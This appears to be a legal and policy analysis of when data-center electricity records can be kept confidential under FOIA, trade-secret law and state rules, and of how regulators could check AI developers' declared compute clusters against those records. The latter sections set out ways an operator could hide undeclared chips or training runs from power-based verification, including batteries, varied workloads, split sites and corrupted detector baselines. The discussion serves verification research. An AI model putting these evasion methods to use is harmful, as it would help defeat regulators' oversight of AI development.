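To justify withholding records under FOIA's Exemption 3, a statute enacted after October 2009 must specifically cite that exemption. EIA's confidentiality pledge is based on a 2018 Act that cites FOIA's main section but not the paragraph containing Exemption 3, so a requester could argue that the Act doesn't qualify. EIA could answer that Congress plainly meant to prevent FOIA releases of protected answers, because the Act expressly treats them as a forbidden use. It could also rely on Exemption 4, since its pledge is an express assurance of privacy.

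### How a company can block a release

Executive Order 12600, issued in 1987, generally requires federal agencies to notify a company before releasing information that may be confidential. The company can object, and an agency that overrules the objection must explain why and give the company time to go to court.

FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require it. In many cases, however, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes withholding mandatory. The Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, operations or certain confidential business data unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The penalty can include a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job. Courts have read the Act as covering at least what Exemption 4 covers, so an official who decides that a site's electricity consumption is confidential normally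 has no discretion to release it. An agency might also argue that, because the Act prohibits disclosure, it does not have to show harm under FOIA's 2016 amendment.

*Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) established how a company can enforce these limits. Chrysler, a defense contractor, sued to stop the government from releasing reports about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to sue, but that the company could challenge the release under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law the cryptocurrency miners used in 2024. Lawyers call this a "reverse-FOIA" suit. Judges usually review the agency's reasons and the evidence it had when it decided, so a company should submit its proof when it first objects.

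Under *Chrysler*, a regulation can also authorize disclosure for the purposes of the Trade Secrets Act if Congress gave the agency power to make that kind of rule and the agency followed the proper procedure. An agency that wants to release site-level figures would be much safer adopting such a rule before it collects them.

### Requesting the same figure from three bodies

Suppose a data center used 700,800 MWh in 2026, and a journalist requests that number from EIA, the Commerce Department and a state utility commission.

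**EIA** received the figure under its confidentiality pledge. It would refuse the request under Exemption 3, and would not need to consult the operator because it is not considering release. The journalist could appeal within the Department of Energy and then sue, but would almost certainly lose. The judge would mainly decide whether the 2018 Act qualifies under Exemption 3 and whether the pledge covers the figure.

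Commerce obtained the figure in a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. If the operator asked for confidential treatment when it answered, Commerce can probably withhold the figure under FOIA Exemption 3, based on section 705's secrecy rule. A requester could argue that the rule doesn't qualify for the exemption because its national-defense exception leaves the President too much discretion.

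The result could change if Commerce got the figure from a utility and nobody had asked for confidentiality or deemed the answer confidential. Commerce would then have to consider Exemption 4 and notify the utility. According to the Department of Justice's guide, the exemption can protect information about a company other than the one that supplied it, so the utility could point to its promise to keep the customer's data private. But the notice goes to whoever submitted the record, so a data-center operator would be wise to have its utility agree to pass on any notice. Otherwise, the operator might not learn of the release until the figure is public.

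When a state commission holds a facility's electricity figure in a sealed exhibit, a journalist seeking it would use the state's records law, because the federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to states. The journalist might also have to ask the commission to lift its protective order. The company would usually have to show that the figure still has value as a secret. The commission could release the figure, keep it sealed or release a less detailed version, and a state court could review that decision.

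| | EIA | Commerce Department | State commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ground for refusing | Exemption 3 | Exemption 3, or Exemption 4 if section 705's secrecy rule doesn't apply | State trade-secret law and the protective order |
| Must someone show harm? | No | Possibly, under Exemption 4 | Often, or that secrecy gives the figure value |
| Who must act to keep it secret? | EIA, by making the pledge | The company that supplies the figure, or Commerce | The company that wants the seal |
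| Likely result | Refusal | Refusal if someone secured confidential treatment | Varies by state, age of the data and quality of the company's evidence |

If the state commission released the facility's electricity figure, the Commerce Department could hardly keep claiming that it is confidential under FOIA Exemption 4, but EIA would still have to refuse to confirm it.

### What a rival could infer

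State laws, like Ohio's, generally require a trade secret to have value because others do not know it. Whether a data center's electricity use meets that test depends heavily on how detailed and recent the figures are.

An annual total of 700,800 MWh means an average draw of 80 MW. A rival who assumed a PUE between 1.1 and 1.4, and a draw of 1.4 to 2 kilowatts for each AI chip with its share of the surrounding equipment, could estimate that the site holds about 29,000 to 52,000 chips running at that power. The rival would learn the site's approximate scale but not which chips it uses, and the estimate would be wrong if half the building ran ordinary cloud services.

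A rival could learn little about the site's costs from the total either. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $42 million a year. If 40,000 chips cost $30,000 each, the operator would have spent $1.2 billion on them, or $300 million a year over four years. A rival that knew the electricity bill would still be missing most of the site's costs, and it wouldn't know the bill if the operator pays a negotiated price.

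Monthly figures reveal an expansion sooner than annual totals do. If a site drawing a steady 80 MW adds a hall that uses 20 MW, its consumption in a 30-day month rises from 57,600 to 72,000 MWh. A rival who saw that figure a few weeks later would know that new equipment was running, perhaps before the company had announced it. An annual total would show the increase less clearly, especially if the hall opened in November.

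Hourly data is the most revealing because it can help distinguish training from serving users' requests, which rise and fall each day. A load that stays high day and night for six weeks and then drops suggests a training run, and a rival might use the end date to guess when a new model will appear. Hourly averages would hide the sub-second swings that make training easier to recognize, and the combined load of several tenants in one building could hide the longer pattern too. Still, an operator has a strong claim to protect recent hourly readings.

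An annual electricity total published a year or more later is much harder to protect as a trade secret, because by then competitors may have seen the new building, the customers it serves and perhaps the model trained there.

Maksimov cites Berkeley Lab researchers who found that few companies report comprehensive data-center electricity use because they consider the details proprietary. That practice supports trade-secret claims, but Meta has published annual electricity use for individual data centers in its environmental reports. A company that publishes these totals cannot easily claim they are secret, though it can still protect monthly readings and forecasts.

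### How far public capacity weakens the claim

Companies often announce a site's capacity, and air permits for backup generators usually list their number and size. A rival that knows a site can draw 100 MW can estimate its annual use at 481,800 to 832,200 MWh by assuming a load factor between 55% and 95%. From the actual figure of 700,800 MWh, the rival would mainly learn how much of the site's capacity the operator uses.

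Publishing a facility's capacity does not make its electricity consumption public, and the consumption figure still has some value, but a published capacity makes claims that disclosure would cause great harm less believable. Permits weaken those claims further for sites with their own gas turbines, because the Clean Air Act does not let companies keep emissions data secret. A rival could use reported emissions to estimate the turbines' fuel use and electricity output.

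A legislature can decide in advance whether the public can obtain facility-level data. California's AB 1577, as introduced, would also require data-center developers to give energy information to local permitting agencies, and would bar both those agencies and the state from revealing an individual customer's consumption. Caltech's copy of the bill includes a finding that this limit on public access is necessary to protect proprietary information. A requester in a state with such a ban would have to rely on permits and announcements that the ban did not cover.

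### Disputes over data-center records

The best-known settlement concerns water. In 2021, The Oregonian asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centers used. The city called the figures a trade secret. The county's district attorney ordered their release, and the city sued the newspaper to avoid complying. In December 2022 the city settled, released past figures and agreed to make future annual figures available. The past figures showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water. The settlement set no precedent, but Google has continued to operate there even though its annual water use is public.

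Midwest Environmental Advocates, a nonprofit law firm, asked Wisconsin's Public Service Commission on 1 October 2025 for unredacted load figures for two data centers. WisPolitics' *Complaint Filed after Public Service Commission Denies Records Request, Claims Confidentiality*, which carries the group's own statement, says that on 17 November the commission released a request to connect a 1,300 MW site in Port Washington but withheld the figure for Meta's site in Beaver Dam. The commission argued that the Beaver Dam record contained trade secrets and that secrecy served the public interest. The group sued, contending that energy data is not a trade secret (Schulz, 2025, *Group sues PSC over Meta data center energy records*).

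The release of one site's load weakens the argument that such figures are inherently secret. It does not settle the Beaver Dam case, because one company may keep secret the kind of figure that another is willing to share.

The Beaver Dam data center's capacity became public faster through the commission's rate case than through the lawsuit. The utility Alliant Energy had redacted the site's demand and the length of its contract. Urban Milwaukee's *Alliant Energy Proposes Special Electric Rates for Meta's Data Center* (2026) reports that some interest groups had signed confidentiality agreements to see the redacted figures. At a hearing in late February 2026, an administrative law judge objected that the redactions prevented "basic functions of open government". Alliant had until the next day to file a new version, which revealed a supply of up to 220 MW over 10 years, according to Urban Milwaukee's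 *PSC Requires Alliant Energy to Disclose Data Center Rates* (2026).

Alliant's lawyer said the redactions were meant to protect the customer's information and help the utility negotiate good terms in future deals. That reason fits the price and termination terms better than the number of megawatts. When the commission approved the contract in May, its chair criticized the "black-box approach" of nondisclosure agreements and corporate pseudonyms, as Urban Milwaukee's *With Sharp Criticism, Regulators Approve Electric Rates For Facebook-Meta Data Center* (2026) reports. The records lawsuit was still pending then, and it is unclear whether a court had decided it by early December.

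Meta has also used the trade-secret argument to avoid giving data to a regulator at all. When Louisiana's utility commission was considering seven gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data center, two advocacy groups subpoenaed the company for the calculations behind its projected demand. Meta, which was not a party to the case, argued that disclosure "will cause irreparable injury" in a competitive industry and that the groups could question the utility instead, according to WWNO's *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (2026).

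In July 2026, an administrative law judge ordered Meta to produce the calculations. On 4 August she found that the utility, Entergy Louisiana, did not have the data behind Meta's projections. Biz New Orleans' *Judge Rejects Meta Challenge in Hyperion Case* reports that she also found too little evidence of trade secrets, and that she noted the commission's rules and an existing confidentiality agreement could protect anything sensitive. Meta had by then announced that the campus would have 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, so the dispute was more about how Meta had calculated its needs than about the size of the project.

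On 12 August the commissioners voted 3–1 to reject the judge's ruling (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key data center information*). The groups appealed to a state court in Baton Rouge in late September, according to an article one of them wrote for The Lens, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026). The judge's approach is more persuasive on this point, because a company's fear of competitors justifies limiting who sees a document but does not show that regulators don't need it.

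A city can defeat a records request by delaying, even when nobody proves that the records contain trade secrets. In November 2026, a judge ruled that Port Washington had broken Wisconsin's open-records law in handling a request about its planned data center (Calvi, 2026, *Port Washington data center*). The judge awarded damages to the neighbor who had sued over the city's delay and omissions (Gaul, 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*). According to an opinion column, the city had also signed an agreement that defined confidential information very broadly and required the city to help the developer fight lawsuits seeking release (WBA Newsroom, *Data center secrecy is unacceptable*). A city generally cannot sign away its duties under a records law, but such an agreement gives it a reason to resist a request it might otherwise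 have granted.

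## Checking declared computing clusters against electricity records

An agency that has obtained a site's electricity records can compare them with an AI developer's declaration of the cluster there. The number and type of declared chips limit how much electricity the cluster can use in a year. A meter reading above that limit means something else is drawing power or the declaration is wrong. A reading below the limit does not rule out undeclared chips, because clusters rarely run at their limit and additional chips could use the remaining electricity.

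### From chips to gigawatt-hours

The calculation has two steps:

declared chips × power per chip × PUE = maximum facility power

maximum facility power × hours × load factor = expected energy

The power per chip must include the chip's share of the server around it. NVIDIA rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at up to 700 watts, and a server with eight H100s at up to about 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip. Counting only the chips would make the estimate 45% too low. Switches and storage outside the servers add a little more, so the agency should ask about those too.

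Suppose a developer declares a cluster that just reaches 10^20 operations a second, the threshold in the 2023 executive order. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. The ordinary "dense" rate is half as high. With an assumed PUE of 1.2, the figures are:

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) = 101,061 chips

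101,061 × 1.275 kW × 1.2 = 154,623 kW, or about 155 MW

154,623 kW × 8,760 hours = about 1,355 GWh a year

A meter reading of 1,500 GWh would contradict the declaration. The site would have drawn an average of 171 MW, 17 MW more than the declaration allows, which could run almost 11,000 more H100s at full power. However, a PUE of 1.33 would raise the maximum to 1,500 GWh without any extra chips, so the agency should get the site's measured PUE before it suspects hidden ones.

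### How much can hide below the maximum

The declared cluster would use about 813 to 1,219 GWh a year at a load factor between 0.6 and 0.9. If the operator also runs 20,000 undeclared H100s, they would draw up to 31 MW. At a load factor of 0.7, the declared chips would use 948 GWh and the undeclared ones 190 GWh. The meter would record 1,138 GWh, which is also what the declared cluster alone would use at a load factor of 0.84.

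An operator could hide even more if the declared chips were less busy. At a load factor of 0.6, their electricity use would be 406 GWh below the top of the expected range, leaving enough for a second cluster half the size of the first.

Idle servers in hyperscale centers draw about 34% of their full power, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited in the Harvard-led study. If AI servers behave similarly, the declared cluster would use roughly 460 GWh a year even when idle. A reading of only 300 GWh would suggest that many chips were switched off, had not arrived or had moved elsewhere, unless the site had its own generators.

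Annual energy use also doesn't show whether a cluster was training a model or answering users' requests. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. At 40% of its theoretical speed, this cluster could finish a run of that size in 29 days and would use at most 107 GWh, far less than the uncertainty in the site's annual total.

### Why the declaration must name the chip

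Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. NVIDIA's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs roughly 2.25 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations a second, and a server with eight of them draws up to about 14.3 kW. The same cluster threshold then corresponds to much less power:

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 10^20 operations a second | 101,061 | 44,444 |
| Maximum power per chip, with its share of the server | 1.275 kW | 1.79 kW |
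| Maximum facility power at a PUE of 1.2 | 155 MW | 95 MW |
| Maximum energy in a year | 1,355 GWh | 835 GWh |
| Expected energy at load factors of 0.6 to 0.9 | 813–1,219 GWh | 501–752 GWh |

A developer that declared H100s but installed B200s could have about 1.6 times the declared computing power, and its electricity use would still match the declaration. To rule this out, the agency would need purchase records or an inspection.

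The declaration must also specify how to count operations, because the H100's advertised rate for 8-bit operations with sparsity is four times its dense 16-bit rate. At the 8-bit rate, about 25,300 chips would reach 10^20 operations a second and need only 39 MW.

### Estimating electricity use from capacity

Without a meter reading, an agency might try to estimate a site's electricity use from its capacity. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, did this for the 403 sites in the Harvard-led study. They multiplied each site's electrical capacity by 8,760 hours and a load factor. They did not know the sites' actual load factors, so they calculated four totals, in terawatt-hours (TWh):

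| Load factor | Basis | Total for 403 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, in facilities built for the servers' rated maximum | 67.7 TWh |
| 0.58 | Ordinary servers, in facilities built for the servers' measured maximum | 81.8 TWh |
| 0.663 | Earlier estimates of how hard servers run | 93.5 TWh |
| 0.70 | Sites used heavily for AI training | 98.6 TWh |

Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that the study's journal version of 16 November 2026 kept the range of 68 to 99 TWh. The highest total is 46% above the lowest for the same buildings. The study's central estimate uses a load factor of 0.58.

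The 0.663 figure is based on the assumption that servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and idle the rest. Guidi and colleagues cite modeling in which this figure overstates a whole facility's load by 9 to 18 percentage points, because owners build in spare capacity for hot weather and growth. That spare capacity is also why their load factors are lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 used above, which applies to the maximum draw of the installed chips.

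Some of these errors cancel out in a national total, but not in an estimate for one site. A site with 155 MW of electrical capacity would use between 650 and 948 GWh a year across the study's range. The difference averages 34 MW, enough to run about 22,000 H100s at full power.

Estimating capacity from a building's size adds another error. Guidi and colleagues used a model to do this for six sites with unknown capacity. On sites with known capacity, the model was off by an average of 10 to 14 MW, depending on how they chose the test sites. The average site in the study had a capacity of only 40 MW.

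Can Hankendi, a data-center researcher who did not work on the study, called its assumptions reasonable and its results "ballpark numbers", according to Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026). Guidi told the outlet that the total was a "floor estimate", because the study left out many sites. The June preprint, however, does not call the total a formal lower bound, since the load factors could be too high. Estimates like these can help an agency decide which sites to examine, but the agency needs a meter reading to check a declaration.

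### When the meter and the declaration cover different things

The check works best when a meter serves only one declared cluster. If the 155 MW cluster shares its meter with 60 MW of ordinary cloud servers, the site could use up to 1,880 GWh a year, so a reading of 1,500 GWh would be unremarkable. The agency would need the operator's submeter readings to separate the cluster's electricity use from that of the cloud servers, and a rule for dividing the energy used by shared cooling equipment.

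If several AI developers lease halls in the same building, the agency would have to add up all their declarations before comparing them with the meter, or use submeter readings for each hall.

On-site power has the opposite effect. Suppose the meter shows 1,100 GWh, well within the expected range, but on-site gas turbines supplied another 350 GWh. The total of 1,450 GWh is above the cluster's maximum. Francesca Dominici, who co-led the Harvard study, told Connecticut Public that companies are increasingly turning to on-site generators, so this problem is likely to grow.

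A developer can also split its chips between sites. The 2023 threshold covered machines in a single data center, so two sites with 50,000 H100s each would both fall below it. The developer would not have to declare either site, so the agency would have nothing to compare with the electricity bills. Utility records could still help if they showed that both sites had the same owner.

Better cooling also frees power for more chips. If the operator reduced its PUE from 1.2 to 1.1, it could add about 9,000 H100s without raising the site's maximum power. An agency that kept using the old PUE would miss them.

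Completely undeclared sites are even harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that five would monitor power consumption to look for hidden facilities. It concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above 10 MW, which it equates to about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The method above gives 15 MW for 10,000 H100s at full power, so the paper's 10 MW figure is closer to typical use than to the maximum.

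Electricity records could help find some of the smaller sites, but a customer drawing 5 MW could just as easily be a factory as a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of an agreement do, as developers become able to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

### What more frequent readings add

Peak demand can reveal undeclared chips even when annual consumption looks normal. The declared cluster can draw at most 155 MW, but with the 20,000 undeclared H100s the site could draw about 185 MW. A single hour at 170 MW would be inconsistent with the declaration. To stay within 155 MW, the operator would have to slow some of its chips whenever the others were busy.

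The agency can also compare increases in monthly readings with the dates in the declaration. Hourly readings give some indication of the type of work, but they can't reliably identify training.

Much faster readings might reveal whether a facility is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

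The most effective tested way to hide training was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, hiding training this way required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

The evidence comes from simulated power data, so the method still needs a test at a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger the method. They did not model a battery large enough to smooth out the load completely, and such a battery would erase the signal. This gap is important because operators already have reasons to smooth their demand to help the grid.

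A sensor closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, recorded the current while the chip was idle or serving users, then looked for activity that did not match those recordings. The method detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

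If every chip in the example had its own sensor and the same false-alarm rate applied, the agency would get about 275,000 false alarms a day. A dishonest operator could also corrupt the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 original samples stopped the method from detecting one kind of hidden training. Kimpson used a single chip and a very small AI model, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a large cluster. No utility collects this kind of data, and an agency would need access to the servers to collect it.

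### Can electricity show how much computing took place?

An operator might declare all its chips honestly but lie about what it did with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes "compute accounting" to address this. The operator would prove how much computing it used for permitted work, and inspectors would subtract that from the maximum its chips could have performed. If too little remained for a prohibited training run, the operator would pass.

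The subtraction is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A developer might report a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors who subtracted only the reported figure would overestimate the chips' spare time.

Electricity use could provide a separate estimate of the total number of operations a cluster's chips perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes measuring the chips' power draw and multiplying the energy used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But the number of operations per unit of energy varies with the workload and the condition of the hardware, and chips also use power to move data and lose some through leakage.

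Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. They assume that the declared work really took place and that inspectors can trust the power meter. Ignoring changes in overhead such as cooling, the limit set by energy is:

hidden work = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each declared operation might use, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose declared work takes up half the capacity, each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one uses 0.5. The operator could do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work equal to 40% of the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit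 into the machine's spare time.

They then measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100s, an older AI chip. In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. They also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of that capacity while using the same total energy as honest work. If H100s behaved similarly, the cluster in the example could hide the computing of 41,000 chips running at full speed without using extra electricity.

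Inspectors can narrow this gap with more access. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the limit to 5.9%, or about 6,000 chips' worth in the example, under the strictest set of conditions, which included the ability to rerun the declared work with known operating settings. Electricity records are therefore much more useful for checking how many chips a site can hold than for checking what those chips did.

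### Which records may lawfully be matched

Whoever makes the comparison must lawfully hold both the declaration and the electricity record, and be permitted to use them for this purpose. The Commerce Department is best placed to hold both if a rule under the Defense Production Act requires developers to declare their clusters.

| Electricity record | Who may use it to check a declaration | Main limit |
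|---|---|---|
| Utility meter readings obtained under section 705 | Commerce | The Act must be in force, and the request must serve one of its purposes |
| Operator's submeter and generator records | Commerce under section 705, or anyone the operator gives them to | The operator measures its own use |
| Form EIA-872 answers given under a confidentiality pledge | Nobody, unless the respondent consents and EIA approves | The law restricts them to statistical purposes |
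| Customer data that FERC obtains from utilities or grid operators | FERC, if the check serves its work under the Federal Power Act | Policing AI declarations is not part of that work |
| Sealed exhibits in a state case | Usually nobody outside the case | The protective order restricts their use |
| Public utility reports, power plant data and permits | Anyone | They seldom give one site's total consumption |

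Commerce can avoid many of the restrictions on other agencies' files by asking the utility directly. For example, a protective order in a state case does not normally stop the utility from giving its own meter readings to a federal agency with the power to demand them.

Outside researchers can use any public electricity figure they find, but they may never see the declaration, because section 705 lets a developer request confidential treatment. They can instead compare public figures with a company's announcements, though an announced capacity may describe a site that is only partly built.

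A developer can also consent to the check by giving an independent auditor its chip inventory and authorizing the utility to release its meter readings. If the developer leases space, the landlord, as the utility's customer, would probably have to authorize the release. Consent would be the most practical option while no federal rule requires declarations, but a developer with something to hide would probably refuse.

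### What a mismatch justifies

A reading above the expected range gives an agency good reason to open an inquiry, but it does not prove that the developer lied. The agency should first check that the meter and the declaration cover the same buildings and the same 12 months. It should then ask the operator for its measured PUE, a list of tenants and the output of any on-site generators.

In the example, these answers might explain all of the extra 145 GWh. If they don't, the agency could ask the developer for purchase records and the number of chips in each hall, then request an inspection. Before it sees the data, the agency should choose the size of mismatch that triggers an inquiry, so that it treats every developer alike.

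Penalizing a false declaration would require stronger evidence. Lying to an agency is a federal crime, but prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was false. The electricity bill would look the same whether the employee who signed the declaration lied or unknowingly used an inventory that left out a newly leased hall.
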